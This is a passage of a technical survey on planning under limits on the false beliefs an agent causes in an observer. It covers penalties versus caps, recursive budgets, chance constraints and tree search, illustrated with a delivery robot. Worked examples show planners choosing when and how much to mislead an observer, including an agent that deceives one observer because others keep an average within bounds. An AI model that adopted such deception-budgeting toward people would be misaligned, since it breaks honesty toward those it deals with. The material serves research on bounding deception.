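Penalties also fit ordinary planning and training software, which maximizes a single number, and developers use them widely, including for language models. This convenience matters less than it might seem. In two tests by Ramirez and colleagues, an adjustable multiplier added about 5% and 2% to the time of a training run, while finding one suitable fixed penalty weight took seven runs. However, adjustable multipliers can oscillate, and fixing that may add more settings to tune.

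A more important advantage of penalties is that some plan is always best, whereas a limit may rule out every plan. Kim and colleagues first wrote one form of deception as a hard constraint, but moved it into the objective because the constraint could leave the planner without a solution. If the designer of the delivery robot sets the cap at 0.1, none of the three routes complies. Even L leaves the observer 0.1 above the cap, so an adjustable multiplier rises without end. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for such a rise as a sign that a constraint cannot be satisfied.

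Penalties fail when a large enough reward outweighs them. Suppose a customer offers the robot a bonus worth 10 for arriving early, which only S allows. An excess penalty with weight 20 was enough to select M before the bonus, but it penalizes S by only 2, so the robot now chooses S.

### Combining them

A *lexicographic* planner ranks its aims and uses a lower one only to choose among plans that are equally good on the higher ones. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* ranks three aims this way. The agent must first maximize its probability of reaching its goal. Among the policies that do so, a linear program finds the most deceptive, and a second program then minimizes path length while holding the deception score at its optimum.

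The planner could limit false belief by first minimizing the excess over the cap and then minimizing cost. The table compares this with the other designs on the three routes.

| Design | Cap of 0.7 | Cap of 0.7, bonus of 10 for S | Cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, w = 6 | L | S | L |
| Average limit | S 5/6, L 1/6 | S 5/6, L 1/6 | No plan |
| Every-case cap | M | M | No plan |
| Excess penalty, w = 20 | M | S | L |
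| Least excess, then least cost | M | M | L |

The last design resists the bonus and still produces a plan when every plan exceeds the cap. In that case, however, it will accept any increase in cost for the smallest reduction in the excess. With a cap of 0.1, it would prefer a route with a cost of 50 and a belief of 0.19 to L, which has a cost of 7 and a belief of 0.2. A designer can limit this by having the planner ignore differences in excess below some small amount.

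Alternatively, the designer can keep the hard cap and specify a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person, for when no plan satisfies it. But the observer sees the fallback too. If she thinks a robot bound for B is three times as likely to wait at the junction as one bound for A, waiting raises her belief from 0.5 to 0.75 and breaks a cap of 0.7. Like silence, a wait that leaves her belief unchanged breaks a level cap if her belief was already above it. And once the robot has set off along S, her belief is already 0.8, so stopping may come too late. The planner therefore has to check before each move that a permissible fallback will still exist afterwards.

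## Does step-by-step planning still work under such a limit?

A planner has to look ahead to the end of the plan before each move to check that a permissible fallback will still exist. Listing every complete plan quickly becomes impractical, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences. *Dynamic programming* avoids listing them by treating the plan as a series of single decisions and solving these from last to first.

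Let V_t(s) be the highest expected reward the agent can still collect if it is in state s at step t. At the final step, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. It then moves back one step at a time, using

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

This procedure is called *backward induction*. With 50 states, two actions and 20 steps, the planner evaluates 2,000 combinations of step, state and action.

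Backward induction relies on *Bellman's principle of optimality*. Chong and colleagues explain that the best policy from the initial state is also the best policy from every state the agent may reach. The planner can therefore decide what to do in a state without knowing how the agent got there or what it would have done if events had gone differently. A limit on false belief can break this independence. Whether the agent may take a misleading step depends on what the observer already believes, which depends on the past. If the limit is an average, whether the step is allowed also depends on what the observer would have believed if events had gone differently.

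### Adding the observer's belief to the state

The dependence on the past is easy to remove if the observer is a fixed-model observer and the agent sees everything she sees. The agent can then calculate her belief at every moment, and the planner can use the product state (s, q), which combines the world state s with her belief q. Lepers and colleagues also assume that the agent sees everything the observer sees, and they consider this realistic especially when the agent's actions fully determine the observer's observations.

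Write U(q, o) for the observer's belief after she starts from q and observes o, and P(s′, o | s, a) for the probability that action a leads to state s′ and observation o. Bellman's equation for the product state is

$$V_t(s,q) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s',\,o} P(s',o \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}\big(s',\,U(q,o)\big) \Big]$$

The product state has to include enough of the observer's current belief to calculate her next belief, and the probability of the capped proposition alone may not be enough. Suppose she gives goal B a probability of 0.4 and then sees a move with likelihood 0.8 if the goal is A, 0.4 if it is B and 0.2 if it is C. If she gave the other 0.6 to A, her belief in B falls to 0.25, but if she gave it to C, her belief in B rises to 0.57. Lepers and colleagues note more generally that the observer's belief about the whole state can be updated from one step to the next, but her belief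 about the one variable of interest often cannot.

The construction fails for a policy-aware observer because U then changes whenever the planner changes the policy, and the planner needs U before it can choose a policy by backward induction. The rest of this section therefore assumes a fixed-model observer.

### A cap that only removes states

An every-case cap on q(f) fits easily into this scheme because the planner can check it in each product state separately. It removes every pair (s, q) in which the observer's belief exceeds the cap. It must then also remove any pair from which the agent cannot avoid a removed one. Let K_t be the set of pairs that remain at step t, with N as the final step:

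$$K_N = \{(s,q) : q(f) \le c\}$$

$$K_t = \{(s,q) : q(f) \le c \text{ and some action leads only to pairs in } K_{t+1}\}$$

In each remaining pair, the agent may take only actions that are certain to lead to K_{t+1}. A policy satisfies the cap in every case exactly when it follows this rule, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with fewer states and actions. Ornik and Topcu note that such a product MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the agent's state, the observer's belief and the time. The agent gains nothing by randomizing, because every action it might draw must itself be allowed, and it can take the best one.

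Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 on a falsehood. Each misleading step doubles the odds, and each clarifying step halves them. A cap of 0.7 on her belief allows odds of up to 7/3. One misleading step raises the odds to 2 and her belief to 0.67, but a second in a row raises them to 4 and 0.8, which exceeds the cap. If the agent puts a clarifying step between the two misleading ones, the odds go from 2 to 1 and back to 2, and the plan stays within the cap.

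The history therefore affects whether a misleading step is allowed only through the current odds. Over T steps, the odds can take 2T + 1 values, from 2^−T to 2^T. For 20 steps, that is 41 values, compared with about a million histories.

Now suppose the delivery robot has four moves to make. At each of the first three, it can choose a misleading move, which costs 1, or a clarifying move, which costs 2 at the first step, 4 at the second and 3 at the third. The fourth move goes through a corridor towards B, costs 1 and is always misleading.

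A planner that checks only the next belief would mislead the observer at the first step, clarify at the second because it has to, and mislead her again at the third. The robot would then be at the corridor with her odds at 2. Her belief would still be within the cap, but the robot would be at a *dead end* because its only available move would raise her belief to 0.8, above the cap.

Backward induction finds the dead end before the robot sets out. The table shows each state the robot could reach without exceeding the cap.

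| Before step | Odds on the falsehood | Best move | Cost from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | None | Dead end |
| 4 | 1/2 or 1/8 | Corridor | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Clarify | 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | Mislead | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Clarify | 8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | Mislead | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | Clarify | 7 |

Once the planner has ruled out entering the corridor with odds of 2, it must also rule out the misleading move at step 3 when the odds are 1. The best plan is to clarify, mislead, clarify and then take the corridor, at a total cost of 7. The robot can make only one misleading move before the corridor, so it makes it at step 2, where clarifying would cost the most.

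The planner has to remove a move if any of its possible outcomes leads to a removed state. A door that jams once in a million trips can therefore rule out a whole route. Any correct planning method would be this strict, because the limit has to hold in every case.

The same approach works for some other limits. For an end-only limit, the planner removes states only at the last step and works back from there. For an every-case limit on the sum of the observer's false beliefs, the planner includes the running total in the product state and removes states where the total exceeds the limit.

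The number of beliefs can be larger than in this example. If evidence came in three fixed strengths, the odds would depend only on how many pieces of each kind the observer had seen, which gives 231 combinations after 20 steps. But if the strength of the evidence varies from place to place, almost every history may lead to a different belief. The planner can then round the odds up to a fixed set of levels after each step. With two hypotheses, any plan that satisfies the cap with the rounded odds also satisfies it with the true, lower ones, but the planner may reject some plans that comply.

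Exact planning remains hard in the worst case. Lepers and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy over a finite number of steps achieves a given value. No known method solves every such problem in less than exponential time, but a modest amount of memory is enough because a program can examine the tree of possible outcomes one branch at a time. Their result covers rewards that depend on the observer's belief. A cap can be written as a very large penalty in such a reward, so the memory bound carries over, but the hardness proof would need adapting.

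### How average limits tie the branches together

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a rover in a cave to show what can go wrong when a limit applies to an average. The rover can take tunnel A, which offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to the wheels, and the expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

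If the sensor reports rocks, the rover's belief that A is rocky rises to 0.8, and the expected damage in A is 8. If it reports no rocks, the expected damage is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes A has an expected damage of 5, which exactly meets the budget of 5. The optimal policy therefore sends it into A even after the sensor has reported rocks, although B is still open. In a simplified version of the problem, always choosing A has a value of 12 and choosing B at the start has a value of 10, and both use up the whole budget. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

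An average limit on false belief leads to the same behaviour. If we divide the damage figures by 10 and read them as an observer's belief in a falsehood, the agent leaves her at 0.8 in half the runs and at 0.2 in the other half, which just meets an average limit of 0.5. By the time the agent misleads her to 0.8, it knows which kind of run it is in and could choose a more honest action. It deceives her anyway because the lower belief in the other runs keeps the average within the limit. The agent does not randomize here, so forbidding random choices would not help her.

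Ho and colleagues trace the problem to a loss of *optimal substructure*, the property that an optimal solution is made up of optimal solutions to independent smaller problems. If the clean runs had left the observer at 0.4 instead of 0.2, leaving her at 0.8 in the other runs would give an average of 0.6 and break the limit. The best choice in one branch depends on how much false belief the policy causes in the other, so the planner cannot solve the branches separately.

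The dependence can also make an agent too careful. Chong and colleagues analyse an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over all runs. In half the runs, chance takes it to a part of the system where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. In the other half, it can earn $10 a step, or earn $20 a step but spend 10% of its time in bad states. The $20 option would meet the limit in those runs alone, but it brings the average over all runs to 15%, so the agent has to take the $10 option. An agent under an average limit on false belief might likewise give up a harmless shortcut with one observer because another, whom it cannot correct, is badly mistaken.

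Chong and colleagues show that a version of Bellman's principle still holds. At each later state, the rest of an optimal policy is still optimal, but for a changed limit. In Haviv's example, the limit for the runs with a choice is 5% instead of 12.5%, because 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. Bellman's equation also holds at every state the agent can reach if the reward includes the penalty with the right multiplier. But to find the changed limit, the planner has to know what happens in the other branches, which backward induction was supposed to make unnecessary. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to things the decision-maker controls.

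Replanning at each step does not solve the problem either. In tests by Ho and colleagues on the simplified cave, a standard solver for constrained POMDPs earned 12.00 but exceeded the running budget in 51% of runs. When the same solver replanned after every step, it never exceeded the budget but earned only 6.12, well below the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the start. Its first move made sense only if it accepted the damage later, but after replanning it avoided the damage.

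A policy is *time-consistent* if an agent would still choose it when reconsidering later. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) requires the remaining policy to be optimal at every stage given the history so far, and stresses that this depends on what "optimal" means at each stage. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, the paper constructs risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent. Time consistency alone is therefore a weak reason to choose a policy. An agent that deceives one observer in two can be time-consistent if its later objectives still give it credit for the observers it did not deceive.

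### A budget for every branch

Ho and colleagues restore step-by-step planning by applying the limit again at every point the agent can reach. They call the result a *recursively constrained POMDP*. The agent starts with a budget equal to the original limit and updates it after each action:

$$d_0 = \hat{c}, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Here ĉ is the limit, b_t is the agent's own belief about the world, and C(b_t, a_t) is the expected cost of action a_t under that belief. Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, since a cost incurred one step later counts for less. At every history, the expected cost of the rest of the policy must fit within the remaining budget. For example, a rover that still has its whole budget of 5 after its sensor reports rocks may not enter a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, because a low expected cost in the case where the sensor reports no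 rocks can no longer offset it.

Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose an optimal policy chooses randomly between two actions at some point. The limits apply to every history that follows either action, so each action must be admissible on its own. The agent can then always take the one with the higher value. On the delivery robot's three routes, the recursive limit would reject the mixture of S and L that met the average limit of 0.7, because a robot that has taken S has already caused a false belief of 0.8. The best remaining choice is M.

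They also prove that Bellman's principle holds again once the planner treats the agent's belief and remaining budget as a single state. As in the robot's corridor, the planner must first identify the dead ends, which are states from which no admissible policy exists, and assign them an infinite cost. Repeated Bellman updates then converge to the correct reward values.

The recursive limit still uses expected costs, so a rover that relied on a wrong "no rocks" report could take 10 units of damage. But if the agent knows the truth and sees everything the observer sees, it knows exactly how much false belief it has caused so far. The recursive limit is then equivalent to requiring the discounted sum of false beliefs to stay within the budget on every run.

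The ARCS algorithm builds a tree of possible histories and keeps upper and lower bounds on the reward and cost from each point. It deletes a point if even the lowest possible cost from there exceeds the remaining budget, deletes an action if any of its outcomes has been deleted, and deletes a point when no actions are left. If ARCS stops, its policy is admissible and within a chosen error of the best one, but on some problems it may never stop.

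On six test problems, ARCS never exceeded the running budget, while the near-optimal solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs exceeded it in 36% to 75% of runs. The comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary solver was only required to meet the limit on average. In one test with three tunnels, the ordinary solver drove into tunnel A 51% of the time even after detecting that A was rocky. The stricter limits reduced reward by widely varying amounts. ARCS earned 11.77 against 11.98 on one rover problem that involves collecting rock samples, but only 6.61 against 10.78 on a larger one.

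### What solvers for constrained POMDPs compute

An agent that is unsure about the world has to plan over its own beliefs as well as the observer's. The usual methods take advantage of the simple way the value of the best choice depends on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a robot can try a door, which is worth 10 if the door is open and −5 if it is locked, or take a detour, which is worth 2 either way. If the robot believes the door is locked with probability p, trying it is worth 10 − 15p, which is a straight line in p. The robot should try the door if p is below 0.53 and take the detour otherwise, so the value of the best choice is the higher of two straight lines.

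Longer plans have the same structure. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) gives the value after any number of Bellman updates as

$$V_t(b) = \max_i\, \alpha_i \cdot b$$

where each vector α_i lists the value of one plan in every possible state. The number of vectors can grow very quickly with each update. *Point-based* methods therefore collect a finite set of beliefs in advance and keep only vectors that are useful at those points. Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Perseus*, exploit the fact that a vector calculated for one belief often improves the value at many others. Their algorithm updates randomly chosen points until the value at every point in the set has improved, which usually requires updating only some of them.

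*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, extends this approach to problems with a limit on expected cost and gives both an exact and an approximate method. The exact method requires solving a minimax problem with quadratic constraints, which is much harder than comparing a list of actions. The approximate method pairs each sampled belief with a sampled amount of cost that the agent may still incur. This resembles the running budget, but the limit still applies only at the start.

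Ho and colleagues point out that these earlier dynamic-programming methods do not find optimal policies, because the problem lacks the substructure that dynamic programming needs. In their tests, the approximate method received no reward on the two larger rock-sampling problems. In the three-tunnel problem, its average cost was 1.62 against a limit of 1, so it exceeded even the average limit it was designed to meet.

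A linear program avoids the difficulty with branches by choosing what to do in all of them at once. It gives an exact answer when there are finitely many product states and the agent can see them. When the agent plans over its own beliefs, there are usually too many possible beliefs to list. Helmeczi and colleagues therefore combine linear programs with a grid of selected beliefs, which gives approximate policies. Such a program replaces a belief between grid points with a weighted mixture of the points around it. For example, if a robot believes a door is locked with probability 0.5, the program might treat the robot as equally likely to be certain that the door is locked or certain that it is unlocked. This makes the robot appear better informed than it is, so the program overstates the reward. The planner has to evaluate the policy in the original problem to learn its true reward and cost.

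Mixtures of grid points are especially unsuitable for a cap on an observer's belief. With grid points at 0.6 and 0.8, the program would represent a belief of 0.72 as 0.6 with probability 0.4 and 0.8 with probability 0.6. The average is right, but under a cap of 0.7, the program would count the belief as within the cap 40% of the time, even though 0.72 is above it.

The vectors are also of little use for the observer's belief. Lepers and colleagues note that rewards in observer-aware problems are usually not linear in that belief, and that the value can jump between nearby beliefs. A cap creates such jumps by itself. In the corridor example, a small change in the odds can turn a state with a finite cost into a dead end. Because the value can jump, their solver stores bounds only for the exact pairs of state and belief it has visited and does not extend them to neighbouring beliefs.

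Approximate solutions can also obscure how much a limit reduces reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares policies learned with and without a constraint after 10,000 rounds of training. The unconstrained policies do not always earn more reward, although an optimal unconstrained policy could never earn less. Both sets of policies come from a simplified model and incomplete training. A designer who compared two such policies might conclude that a limit on false belief does not reduce reward, when in fact the solver failed to find the better unconstrained plan.

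### When the agent cannot see what the observer saw

All of this becomes harder if the observer may have looked away. The agent then has only a probability for each belief she might hold, which Ornik and Topcu update after every action. If Pr_t(B) is the probability that the observer holds belief B at time t, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{t+1}(B) = \sum_{B'} \Pr\nolimits_t(B')\, f(s_t, B', a_t, B)$$

where f gives the probability that action a_t in state s_t changes her belief from B′ to B. If the agent finds out what she believes at some point, it sets that probability to 1 and continues from there. If it knows her initial belief and every change follows with certainty, the problem reduces to the earlier one.

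Suppose the observer whose odds double or halve now misses each step with probability 0.2 and learns nothing from a step she misses. The agent plans to mislead, clarify and mislead again, which was permissible when she saw everything. Now there is a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 that she sees both misleading steps but misses the clarifying one, which would leave her odds at 4 and her belief at 0.8. Under an every-case cap of 0.7, the agent could take only one misleading step in the whole plan, however many clarifying steps it added, because she might miss all the clarifying ones.

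The designer will usually have to accept a chance limit instead, which allows the observer's belief to exceed the 0.7 cap with probability up to ε. The plan complies if ε = 0.15 but not if ε = 0.05. The agent can meet the stricter limit by adding a clarifying step at the beginning. The observer's belief then exceeds the cap only if she sees both misleading steps and misses both clarifying ones, which has a probability of 0.0256. The extra step served no purpose under the cap when she saw every step, but it helps here because she may miss the other clarifying step.

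To plan under a chance limit, the agent has to track the probability of reaching each belief without having broken the cap. At the end, these probabilities must sum to at least 1 − ε. The probability of breaking the cap is the average of a quantity that is 1 in runs that break it and 0 in the others, so a chance limit can make the choices allowed in one branch depend on those made in other branches, just as a limit on average belief does.

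Suppose the agent will learn, before its last step, whether the observer saw the clarifying step. With ε = 0.15, it may still plan to mislead her in either case, because the overall probability of breaking the cap is 0.128. But if it learns that she missed the clarifying step, that probability rises to 0.64, the chance that she saw the first misleading step and will see the second. The chance limit still lets the agent go ahead, because it is calculated at the start and includes the case in which she saw the clarifying step.

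Ho and colleagues suggest that recursive limits would also help with constraints on probability. In this example, the agent would have to keep the probability of a violation at or below 0.15 given everything it had learned, so it could not take the second misleading step after discovering that she had looked away. RAO\*, an existing solver for chance-constrained problems, does something similar by applying the constraint from every non-final belief in its search tree. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that its test for discarding actions checks only a necessary condition, so an action that passes may still break the limit and the planner has to check it again. For their own probabilistic constraint, they propose a test that keeps only actions that comply. Their planner works with the robot's own belief, which the robot knows after each observation. An agent that can't see what the observer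 saw would have to run such a test on its estimate of her belief, and the result would depend on how well it had guessed when she was looking.

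## How are large problems solved approximately, and which guarantees remain?

Exact planning over product states works as long as the planner can list the observer's possible beliefs. When each step doubled or halved her odds, 20 steps gave only 41 beliefs, because every step carried the same amount of evidence. But if an observer watches a robot in a maze with 100 cells and five possible goals, and is unsure of both its position and its goal, her belief consists of 500 probabilities, and almost every history changes them differently. Lepers and colleagues therefore describe the product problem as an MDP with infinitely many states. The agent can reach only finitely many of these states in a finite number of steps, but the number of reachable states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

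### How hard the exact problem is

Miura and Zilberstein proved in 2021 that, in observer-aware planning with a Bayesian observer, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any policy achieves at least a given value over a given number of steps. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Their proof translates QSAT, a known PSPACE-hard problem, into observer-aware planning. QSAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that ..." is true. Planning has a similar alternation, since the agent chooses an action, chance determines the outcome, and the agent chooses again.

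For agents that can also send messages, Miura and Zilberstein state in 2024 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and can be solved with a modest amount of memory. Their printed proof shows only the hardness, by noting that an agent whose only message is silence faces the original problem. The memory bound probably follows from examining the tree of outcomes one branch at a time, provided the number of steps is not too large relative to the problem's description.

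In the worst case, the problem is at least as hard when the observer sees only part of what happens as when she sees everything. Lepers and colleagues show that any observer-aware MDP with the usual Bayesian observer can be converted into their partially observable version by making the agent's type a hidden part of the state. The problem is already hard when the observer sees everything, because her belief depends on the history.

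These results concern rewards that depend on belief, but a cap can make planning hard even with ordinary costs and no chance events. Suppose each step offers a cheap misleading move and an expensive clarifying one, and the strength of the evidence varies between steps. Each misleading move saves money but raises the observer's log-odds on the falsehood, which an end-only cap limits at the final step. Finding the cheapest plan is then the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is NP-hard if the strengths can be arbitrary whole-number multiples of some unit of log-odds. Rounding the strengths to a few levels makes the problem manageable, which is why rounded odds work well for two hypotheses. With 500 probabilities, the rounded values have too many combinations.

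### Accepting or rejecting a plan early

If the planner can't examine every future, it can sample some. For a chance limit, it simulates m sequences of what the observer might see, calculates her beliefs along each, and counts the sequences in which those beliefs stay within the cap. The plan passes if these sequences make up at least 1 − ε of the sample.

Zhitnikov and Indelman noticed that a planner can often decide before it has simulated all m sequences. After n sequences, of which k complied, the final share must satisfy

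$$\frac{k}{m} \;\le\; \text{final share} \;\le\; \frac{k + (m-n)}{m}$$

The lower bound is the fraction of sequences that would comply with the cap if all the remaining ones violated it, and the upper bound is the fraction if all the remaining ones complied. The planner accepts the plan when the lower bound reaches 1 − ε and rejects it when the upper bound falls below 1 − ε. With m = 300 and ε = 0.05, it can reject a plan after 16 violations but needs 285 compliant sequences to accept one. A plan that misleads the observer half the time fails after about 32 sequences, while a plan that misleads her 1% of the time needs about 288 to pass. The verdict is always the same as if the planner had simulated all 300.

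In a simulated mapping task, Zhitnikov and Indelman compared 30 candidate paths with 300 sampled sequences each. The limit required a path to reduce the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. With ε = 0.023, the planner rejected all 30 paths after 459 of the 9,000 sequences and took 78 seconds instead of 1,171. With ε = 0.3, it rejected 29 paths and needed 3,559 sequences. With ε = 0.9, it rejected none and needed all 9,000, because it could accept a path after 30 successes but still had to simulate the other sequences to estimate the path's reward.

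Early acceptance could save more computation under a limit on false belief, because the cost of a plan often doesn't depend on what the observer sees. The delivery robot has the cost of each route before it simulates any observer, so it could test its plans in order of increasing cost and stop at the first one that meets the limit.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also save time by using quickly computed upper and lower bounds on the limited quantity. Bayes' rule provides such bounds for an observer with many hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a weight equal to its prior multiplied by the likelihood of everything she has seen. Her false mass is the total weight of the false hypotheses divided by the total weight of all hypotheses. If the truth has a weight of 0.03 and two false hypotheses together have 0.08, her false mass is at least 0.08/0.11, or 0.73, whatever the other weights are. If the cap is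 0.7, the planner can reject the sequence without updating hundreds of other weights. Using the old weights for false hypotheses that the planner has not updated gives an upper bound, because likelihoods never exceed 1 and so an update cannot raise a weight.

The experiments tested fixed sequences of actions. A fixed sequence cannot include a conditional step such as "clarify again if she looked away", so an agent that learns what the observer saw while acting needs to search over policies.

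### Searching a tree of beliefs

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a tree of possible histories and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each pass, or query, starts at the present situation, chooses an action, samples an outcome and repeats this down the tree. On the way back up, it updates the average reward recorded for each action. At history h, the search chooses the action a with the highest score

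$$\hat{Q}(h,a) + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(h)}{n(h,a)}}$$

where Q̂ is the average reward so far, n(h) counts visits to the history, n(h, a) counts uses of the action there, and k is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

Miura and Zilberstein use this method for observer-aware planning, with a world state and an observer belief at each node. The search calculates beliefs only for the histories it visits. Messages still multiply the number of choices. In one of their mazes, nine moves and five messages make 45 combinations, so they split each decision into a choice of move and a choice of message.

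The same maze shows why looking ahead matters. The agent is heading for goal C, and the message "green" applies to goals A, C and D. If the agent sent it immediately, the observer would assign high probabilities to all three. The agent instead moves north-east first, which makes D unlikely, then sends "green" to make E unlikely and "square" to make A unlikely. A planner that compared only the observer's next beliefs could miss this order. But these searches maximize a weighted sum of task reward and belief reward, so they don't enforce a cap on false beliefs.

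Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, build the cap into the search. The planner checks each new belief that a query produces against the threshold. If the belief fails, the planner deletes the action that led to it and everything below that action. This enforces an every-case limit, since one failing belief is enough to rule out an action.

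The planner must also correct the averages higher up the tree. Suppose the search has visited a node ten times with an average reward of 6, and four of those visits used a forbidden action with an average of 9. The forbidden action contributed 36 of the total reward of 60, so the other six visits contributed 24 and the corrected average is 4. Without this correction, a move that leads towards a high-reward but forbidden shortcut would look better than it is. This problem is likely to be common under limits on false belief, because misleading routes often have high rewards. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that an ordinary search over continuous actions would keep sampling forbidden actions forever if they make up any positive share of the choices.

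Earlier work by Zhitnikov and Indelman proves that, when the limit must hold in every case, this kind of deletion is necessary and sufficient for the sampled futures to comply. When some violations are allowed, the planner has to count them. Zhitnikov and Indelman use the fact that if a belief violates the limit, so does every future that passes through it. If each action has three sampled outcomes and the plan has four steps, there are 81 futures. A violation after two steps means that nine of them violate the limit, more than the eight allowed when ε = 0.1, so the planner can reject the plan immediately.

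### What the deletion guarantees

The guarantee holds at any point in the search, but only for the beliefs sampled so far. A planner stopped early never returns an action that those samples have shown to be forbidden, but it may return one whose bad outcome it hasn't yet sampled.

Zhitnikov and Indelman show how large this gap can be in a task where a robot pushes a puck towards a goal and both must avoid the edges. The strictest setting required every sampled belief to give a collision probability of zero, but with 1,500 queries per decision, only 4 of 20 runs were free of collisions. The planner had sampled too few observations per action to find the dangerous ones.

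Also checking the robot's belief after it acts but before it receives an observation greatly reduced the gap. This earlier belief is the average of all the beliefs that could follow, so if it fails the threshold, at least one of them must fail too. At the strictest setting, the extra check raised the share of safe runs to 100%, but the puck never reached the goal, whereas it did in 90% of runs without the check. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of safe runs rose from 30% to 70%, and the puck still reached the goal in 80% of runs instead of 90%. Each setting had only 20 runs, but these differences in safety are too large to attribute to chance.

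The extra check does not work directly for a fixed-model observer, because her belief before she sees the robot move is the average of her later beliefs only if the robot behaves as she expects. For example, before the delivery robot moves, she gives goal A a probability of 0.5, which passes a threshold of 0.3. If the robot always takes S, her probability always falls to 0.2, which fails. The planner has to average her later beliefs using the robot's true probabilities or, when an action has only a few outcomes, check each one.

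In some versions of their method, the planner discards the possible states in which the robot has already crashed, because a robot that is still moving can't have crashed. An observer can still hold a false belief while the plan continues, so a planner can't discard the observer's errors in the same way and must carry them forward.

Sampling can also make the search too strict. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that if the robot's motion errors could be any size, the search would eventually sample a collision for every action, so they assume bounded errors. An observer watching through a noisy camera raises the same problem, because an unlucky enough image could convince her of almost anything. With unbounded noise, an every-case cap could eventually remove every action. In one of their mapping tests, the planner did remove every action at some point, with standing still removed last. A designer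 can avoid this by bounding the noise, if that is realistic, or by using a chance limit.

One version of the search has a proof of convergence. As the number of visits n to a node grows, its estimated value comes close to the best value under the limit with probability at least

$$1 - C\,e^{-h n^{\eta}}$$

for some positive constants C, h and η. The proof requires bounded rewards and a positive chance of sampling an action close to the best one. It does not give values for the constants, so a designer can't use it to work out how many queries are enough. For a fixed-model observer and a finite set of actions, the argument should carry over, because the search gives every history its own node and doesn't need neighbouring beliefs to have similar values. Nobody appears to have written out that proof.

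### Adjusting a multiplier during the search

Deletion works for limits that must hold in every case. For a limit on an average, the search must allow some histories to exceed the threshold if others compensate. *Dual ascent* allows this by using a combined reward in each query, equal to the task reward minus λ times the limited quantity. After each query, the planner raises λ if its estimate of the average is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below.

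For a fixed-model observer, each history in the tree would record both the task reward and her false belief. In the three-route example, where the right multiplier was 5, a planner that runs out of time at λ = 4.9 returns S and one that runs out at λ = 5.1 returns L, so neither finds the best mixture of the two.

Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that dual ascent guarantees a plan that satisfies the constraint only once it converges, and an agent with a few seconds to decide never gets that far. To save time, existing planners also change the multiplier after a single query, before the search has found the best plan for the previous value.

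They compared their method with CPFT-DPW, an existing dual-ascent planner for continuous problems. To make the limits match, they gave CPFT-DPW a cost of 1 for each belief below the threshold and limited the average cost to zero. Because the measured cost is never below this limit, the multiplier can never fall, and it keeps rising as long as the tree contains violations.

| Task | Planner | Queries per decision | Runs with a collision | Average reward |
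|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | CPFT-DPW | 1,000 | 0 of 70 | −46,500 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Deletion | 1,000 | 0 of 70 | −28,086 |
| Light and dark corridor | CPFT-DPW | 15 | 16 of 70 | −75.67 |
| Light and dark corridor | Deletion | 15 | 0 of 70 | −115.27 |

In the first task, a vacuum cleaner had to find the exit of a room without entering a forbidden area. CPFT-DPW never reached the exit and moved as far from the forbidden area as it could. Zhitnikov and Indelman explain that the averages in its tree include every action the search has tried. A safe position near the forbidden area gets a poor estimate because the search has also tried driving into the area from there, and a large multiplier magnifies the effect. A planner for an observer could be too cautious in the same way. It might avoid the middle route, which leaves her in acceptable doubt, because some continuations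 it would never choose would mislead her.

In the second task, a robot had to reach a narrow target between a cliff and a pit while unsure of its position. The method that deletes actions avoided every collision but earned less reward. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that the method constantly finds better actions than the baseline in terms of the objective. The test also put CPFT-DPW at a disadvantage, since it had 15 queries to choose among 13 actions. The test shows what can happen when a dual-ascent planner has almost no time, but it is little evidence of how one performs with enough time.

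Most dual-ascent planners apply the limit only at the start of the plan, so they can allow a high false belief on one branch if other branches keep the average low. The rover that continued into the rocky tunnel had the same problem. A recursive form can give each history its own multiplier and adjust it according to the budget remaining after that history. If the observer has already reached a false belief of 0.8 on one branch, the multiplier for that branch would rise even if the overall average were low. Each multiplier is then estimated from fewer simulated histories, so the planner needs more queries.

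Zhitnikov and Indelman describe another remedy, in which the planner chooses among ready-made manoeuvres instead of single actions. This gives some protection when the search stops early, but someone has to design the manoeuvres and make sure each is acceptable where the agent starts it. For the delivery robot, a manoeuvre might be "take the long route until the observer's belief in B is below 0.3, then choose the most efficient path".

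### Learning to predict violations

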